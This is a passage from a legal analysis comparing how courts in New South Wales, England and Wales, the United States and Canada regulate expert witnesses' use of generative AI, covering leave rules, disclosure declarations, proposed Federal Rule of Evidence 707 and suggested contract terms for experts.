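But few experts are likely to apply. If an application took the lawyers and the judge eight hours in total, and AI saved the expert only four hours of drafting, the application would not be worth making. It would clearly be worth making if AI were to classify 50,000 customer complaints that a person could read at one a minute, because that would save more than 800 hours. The rule therefore probably works as a near-total ban on AI drafting but leaves room for large analyses. That may be a good result, since experts most easily adopt a tool's reasoning when they use it for drafting.

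The same burdens also give a careless expert a reason to hide AI use, since someone who uses ChatGPT secretly avoids both applying for leave and attaching the prompts. Apple's argument about em dashes showed how hard it is to prove AI use from the text alone. The limits of the ban are also uncertain. An expert might ask a chatbot to challenge a finished opinion, find one of the chatbot's arguments convincing and write it up without help. The chatbot drafted none of the report but arguably helped to "prepare" its content, so a cautious expert would apply for leave.

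New South Wales has also amended its court rules on generative AI, including the code of conduct for expert witnesses, according to the legal publisher By Lawyers. Experts must confirm in their reports that they have read the code and agree to follow it, which makes it harder for them to claim that the instructing lawyer never mentioned the practice note.

Leave to draft with AI does not remove the note's limits on confidential material. The version published in the NSW Government Gazette, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), restricts the use of material such as documents under suppression orders and documents produced on subpoena. An expert with leave would still have to keep these out of a public chatbot.

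### A declaration in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council published its final report on AI and court documents on 29 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) notes that the Council rejected any requirement to get permission before using AI. Experts would declare whether AI had generated or influenced the "substantive content" of their reports. Witnesses of fact, who testify about what they saw or did, would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the content of their evidence.

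Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) quotes the Council's definitions of "generate" and "influence". To generate means the "production or modification of substantive content by an AI tool", whether or not anyone intended it. A tool influences content if it does not produce it but affects its "selection, analysis, development or evaluation". The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that this covers facts, evidence, opinions, reasoning and argument.

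Most of the experts in the earlier cases would have had to make the declaration. GPT-4o generated paragraphs for Hancock. The OpenAI models in the Connecticut case influenced Oreskes's report by selecting the documents she read, though they wrote none of it. Copilot probably influenced Ranson's damages figure if its answer made him confident enough to use it. Lehnert is the most likely exception, because he asked ChatGPT about his splitting maul after finishing the report and changed nothing.

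The definition of "generate" also covers accidents, such as a grammar correction that makes a surgeon's opinion sound more certain. She ought to declare that change, but a declaration cannot reveal errors that the expert missed, and if she notices this one she will presumably change it back.

#### Why witnesses and experts would sign different declarations

The Council wants witnesses of fact to give evidence in their own words. In its report, it likens AI that generates or influences a statement to witness coaching. Lewis Silkin connects this with *R v FGD* (2026), in which the Court of Appeal warned that nobody may coach a witness on the substance of the evidence, with AI or by any other means. For experts, the Council aims for transparency. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), an expert's declaration should contain enough detail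 for the other side and the court to test the evidence.

An expert's opinion is also supposed to be the expert's own, but this need not rule out AI influence, because experts may rely on other people's work if they can explain why they accept it. By contrast, a witness to a car crash cannot adopt someone else's memory of whether the light was red. If an AI tool suggests that it was, the witness can check the suggestion only against a memory that the suggestion may already have altered.

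The Council's earlier proposals were narrower for witnesses. In February, it proposed that lawyers declare that they had not used AI to generate the content of a trial statement, including by altering or strengthening it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Civil Justice Council Publishes Consultation On Use Of AI*). The final version also covers AI that influenced the content, and has the witness make the declaration. Lewis Silkin worries that "influenced" could catch sensible uses, such as putting raw evidence in chronological order, and the Council itself recommends that the rules identify which activities count. A witness who is unsure whether a use counts cannot honestly sign the declaration, so broad wording does more harm there than with experts, who can add a paragraph to their report.

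#### What an expert would have to disclose

The Council recommends guidance based on three questions for experts: whether AI generated or influenced the substance of their evidence, what information others would need to scrutinise the method and analysis, and whether that information includes the name of the tool. It chose not to define AI by its technology because, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), a technical definition would soon be out of date and parties might waste money arguing over whether a particular program fell within it.

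These questions are sensible, but the declaration has a weakness. An expert would make it only if AI had affected the substance, so a report with no declaration could mean that the expert did not use AI, judged its influence too slight or had never heard of the rule. In Bond Solon's 2025 survey, 80% of experts had not used AI in their work. If most reports properly contain no declaration, nobody will notice when one is missing. The Council could easily fix this by making every expert sign a statement either way, as it plans to make every witness of fact sign a declaration. An expert who wanted to conceal AI use would then have to lie rather than say nothing.

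Ontario may require more detailed disclosure. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that drafted the proposals, describes rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind AI-generated evidence. A separate process would cover AI output in expert reports. Experts could easily hand over their prompts, but few could say much about how OpenAI or Anthropic trained a commercial model.

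None of the English recommendations is in force. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee has to consider them first, and Gowling WLG thinks the April update to the rules could include changes. Sir Colin Birss, who chairs the working group, will be the next Master of the Rolls, the judge in charge of civil justice, and this probably improves the recommendations' chances. The recommendations cover only civil cases. *Cornwall* was a family case, so a social worker in the same position would still have no duty to make this declaration unless the family rules changed too.

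### Rule 707 and evidence without an expert

The American proposal addresses a different concern, that a party might avoid the reliability test for experts by not calling one. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the federal committee on evidence rules. His May 2026 report, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Rule 702, which tests the reliability of expert opinions, does not clearly apply to that witness because he offers no opinion of his own.

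Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. It would apply if AI produced the evidence, no expert witness presented it, and Rule 702 would have applied if a witness had given the same opinion. The party offering the evidence would then have to meet the same four requirements that apply to expert testimony, including sufficient data and a reliable method. Under the committee's latest draft, that party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party would also have to give the other side notice before trial.

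#### How an expert who adopts AI output falls outside the rule

Rule 707 does not apply if an expert testifies and presents the output as part of her opinion. Furman's committee thinks this leaves no gap, because Rule 702 already covers AI that an expert uses to reach a conclusion. In testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness quoted the committee's reporter, who was concerned that applying both rules to the same evidence could create a "confusing system" in which a judge would evaluate the machine under one rule and then the expert under the other.

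The committee is right about the law, but the proposal could still have an odd effect in practice. Its draft note gives judges a useful list of things to consider about an AI system:

- whether the training data represents the people in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
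- whether independent evaluators have tested it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how it works.

Rule 702 has no such list for AI. Suppose a hospital wants to use a program that reads heart scans to prove that a scan was normal. If it offers the program's result alone, a judge would go through the list. If a well-qualified cardiologist looks at the result and agrees with it, a busy judge might concentrate on the cardiologist's training and experience, and the hospital might face fewer questions about the program simply because a person had endorsed it. Judges are free to prevent this by using the list under Rule 702 as well.

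The draft is less strict about systems that nobody can explain than Garnham was in *Abbott*, the English hearing-loss case. The American committee would also reject most of them, but it would let an expert overcome the problem by describing how the developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low. That probably would not have been enough for the neural network in *Abbott*, whose measured error rate was in doubt.

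#### Objections to the proposal

The committee voted 8–1 to publish the first version in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records that the committee later received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings. Furman reports that a few critics saw no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied, he reports, that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

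Most commentators thought the original phrase, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, feared that the phrase would include location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit, according to Maya Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* in the National Law Review. Others objected to the cost of hiring technical experts, which a large company can afford much more easily than an injured worker. Williams also reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence.

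The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage the unreliable evidence it was meant to keep out. This is plausible if parties read a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert as encouragement to save the expert's fee. The redraft makes that reading much less attractive by normally requiring an expert, and the committee says in its draft note that it does not intend to encourage parties to go without one.

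The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which only partly solves the problem of breadth. Its definition, borrowed from a 2020 Act of Congress, covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Read literally, that could include a spreadsheet that forecasts investment returns. The draft note refers judges to a longer description in the same Act, of systems that perceive an environment and build models from it, which fits a spreadsheet much less well. Specialists who spoke to the committee in Boston on October 15 also struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

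#### Where Rule 707 stands in December 2026

Rule 707 remains a draft. In May, the committee decided not to publish the new version for comment until it had heard from the specialists. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on November 3 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that the rule, even if the committee revived it, was more than three years from taking effect. On the usual timetable, if the committee approved a draft in spring 2027, it could publish the draft that August and take comments until February 2028. The judiciary's governing body could then approve the rule in September 2028, the Supreme Court could adopt it by May 2029, and it would take effect that December unless Congress objected. By then, the AI systems the committee had in mind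 when drafting the rule would be several years old.

### AI opinions with no expert at all: *Shirran*

A Canadian tribunal has already dealt with the kind of evidence that Rule 707 addresses, without a special rule. In *Shirran v. Strata Plan KAS 4004* (2026), the British Columbia dispute over bugs and vegetable plants, it gave no weight to AI opinions offered without a human expert.

*Shirran* gives some support to the view that existing law is enough, but it was an easy case. Nobody seems to have offered proof that the tool was good at tracing infestations, and the tribunal could read the opinions and then disregard them. An American judge, by contrast, may have to decide whether jurors should see such evidence at all.

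With such proof, the two approaches could lead to different results. Suppose a program that identifies insects from photographs has been right in 990 of 1,000 independent tests. Under the American draft, a judge might admit its result without an expert in an exceptional case. Under the reasoning in *Shirran*, a tribunal would give the result no weight, because a program is not a person with qualifications. The *Shirran* approach seems too strict for a narrow, well-tested tool, but right for a chatbot's opinion on who caused an infestation, which combines biology, the layout of the building and what the neighbours did.

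### Contract terms for experts

Lawyers do not have to wait for any of these rules. They can put terms on AI use into the expert's contract, as Brewster suggests, and By Lawyers has already updated its standard letters for instructing experts in New South Wales. A contract that would prepare an expert for all three systems could contain terms like these:

1. The expert will ask the lawyer in writing before using AI for any analysis or drafting, and will name the tool, the purpose and the documents involved.
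2. The expert will not put case documents into a tool that may share them or train on them.
3. The expert will save the prompts, outputs and first drafts until the case and any appeal are over.
4. The expert will check every output that the report relies on against the original document, or by a separate calculation, and will not use the same tool for the check.
5. The same terms apply to the expert's assistants.

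The fourth term needs to be that specific because an expert could believe he had kept a promise to "verify all AI output" by asking ChatGPT to review its own answer. In New South Wales, the Land and Environment Court already forbids lawyers to use generative AI to verify the citations in their written submissions. A contract can hold experts to the same standard for facts and figures.

The third term is likely to make some lawyers nervous because the other side may later obtain whatever the expert saves. But a contract that tells the expert to delete the prompts would be a mistake in most cases. A court may reject the whole opinion if the expert cannot explain the method, and a written instruction to delete would look terrible if the opponent saw it. A lawyer who does not want the other side to read an expert's prompts can instead ban the expert from using AI for the analysis.

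The terms are limited because the lawyer enforces them for the client, not for the court. A lawyer who is happy with a one-sided report has little reason to complain about how the expert produced it.

### One rewritten draft in three places

Suppose two sisters are in a legal dispute over the value of a bakery they own together. An accountant studies the accounts, finds an annual profit of $200,000 and asks an AI tool to draft the analysis section of her report. The draft values the bakery at $800,000, four times its annual profit, on the basis that small food businesses usually sell for about that multiple. She then rewrites every sentence but keeps the multiple of four without checking what similar bakeries have sold for.

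| | New South Wales | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Recommended | Rule 702 in force, Rule 707 a draft |
| Before she asks for the draft | Get the court's leave | No permission needed | No permission needed |
| In the report | Identify the AI-assisted section and the program, and attach a record of use | Declare the AI use and explain it well enough for others to test | Give the basis and reasons for the opinion, with no specific duty to mention AI drafting |
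| Left unchecked | Whether she had good grounds for the multiple | Whether she recognised the AI's influence, and how well she checked it | The AI's role, if nobody asks |

In New South Wales, an expert who rewrites the section still needs the court's leave, because the ban applies to drafting with AI. If she had leave, the other sister's lawyer would see from the attached prompts that she had asked the tool for a valuation. The prompts alone might not show that the number four came from the tool's answer, so the court should order her to attach the first draft too.

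Under the English proposal, the expert would have to declare her use of the tool even though every word is now hers, because it affected how she developed the opinion. Her declaration would also have to be fairly specific. "I used AI to help draft section 4 and have reviewed the contents" would be true but almost useless, because the other side needs to know that the tool suggested the multiple and that she did not compare it with actual sales.

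In the United States, Rule 707 would not apply, because the accountant would testify. She would have to satisfy Rule 702, and her weakness there is that she has no sales data to support the multiple. It is doubtful that the other side could get her drafting prompts, since the judge in Nevada protected similar ones and the Connecticut ruling was about prompts that selected documents. If one sister offered the tool's valuation without the accountant, Rule 707 would apply if it were in force, and the valuation would probably fail.

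Each of the three systems also lets the other side question the accountant, which is when the unsupported multiple is most likely to be discovered. A multiple of three instead of four would lower the bakery's value by $200,000, to $600,000, so the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to ask why she chose four. The lawyer will probably ask about the multiple first if they know that an AI tool proposed it, but may otherwise spend the time on other questions.
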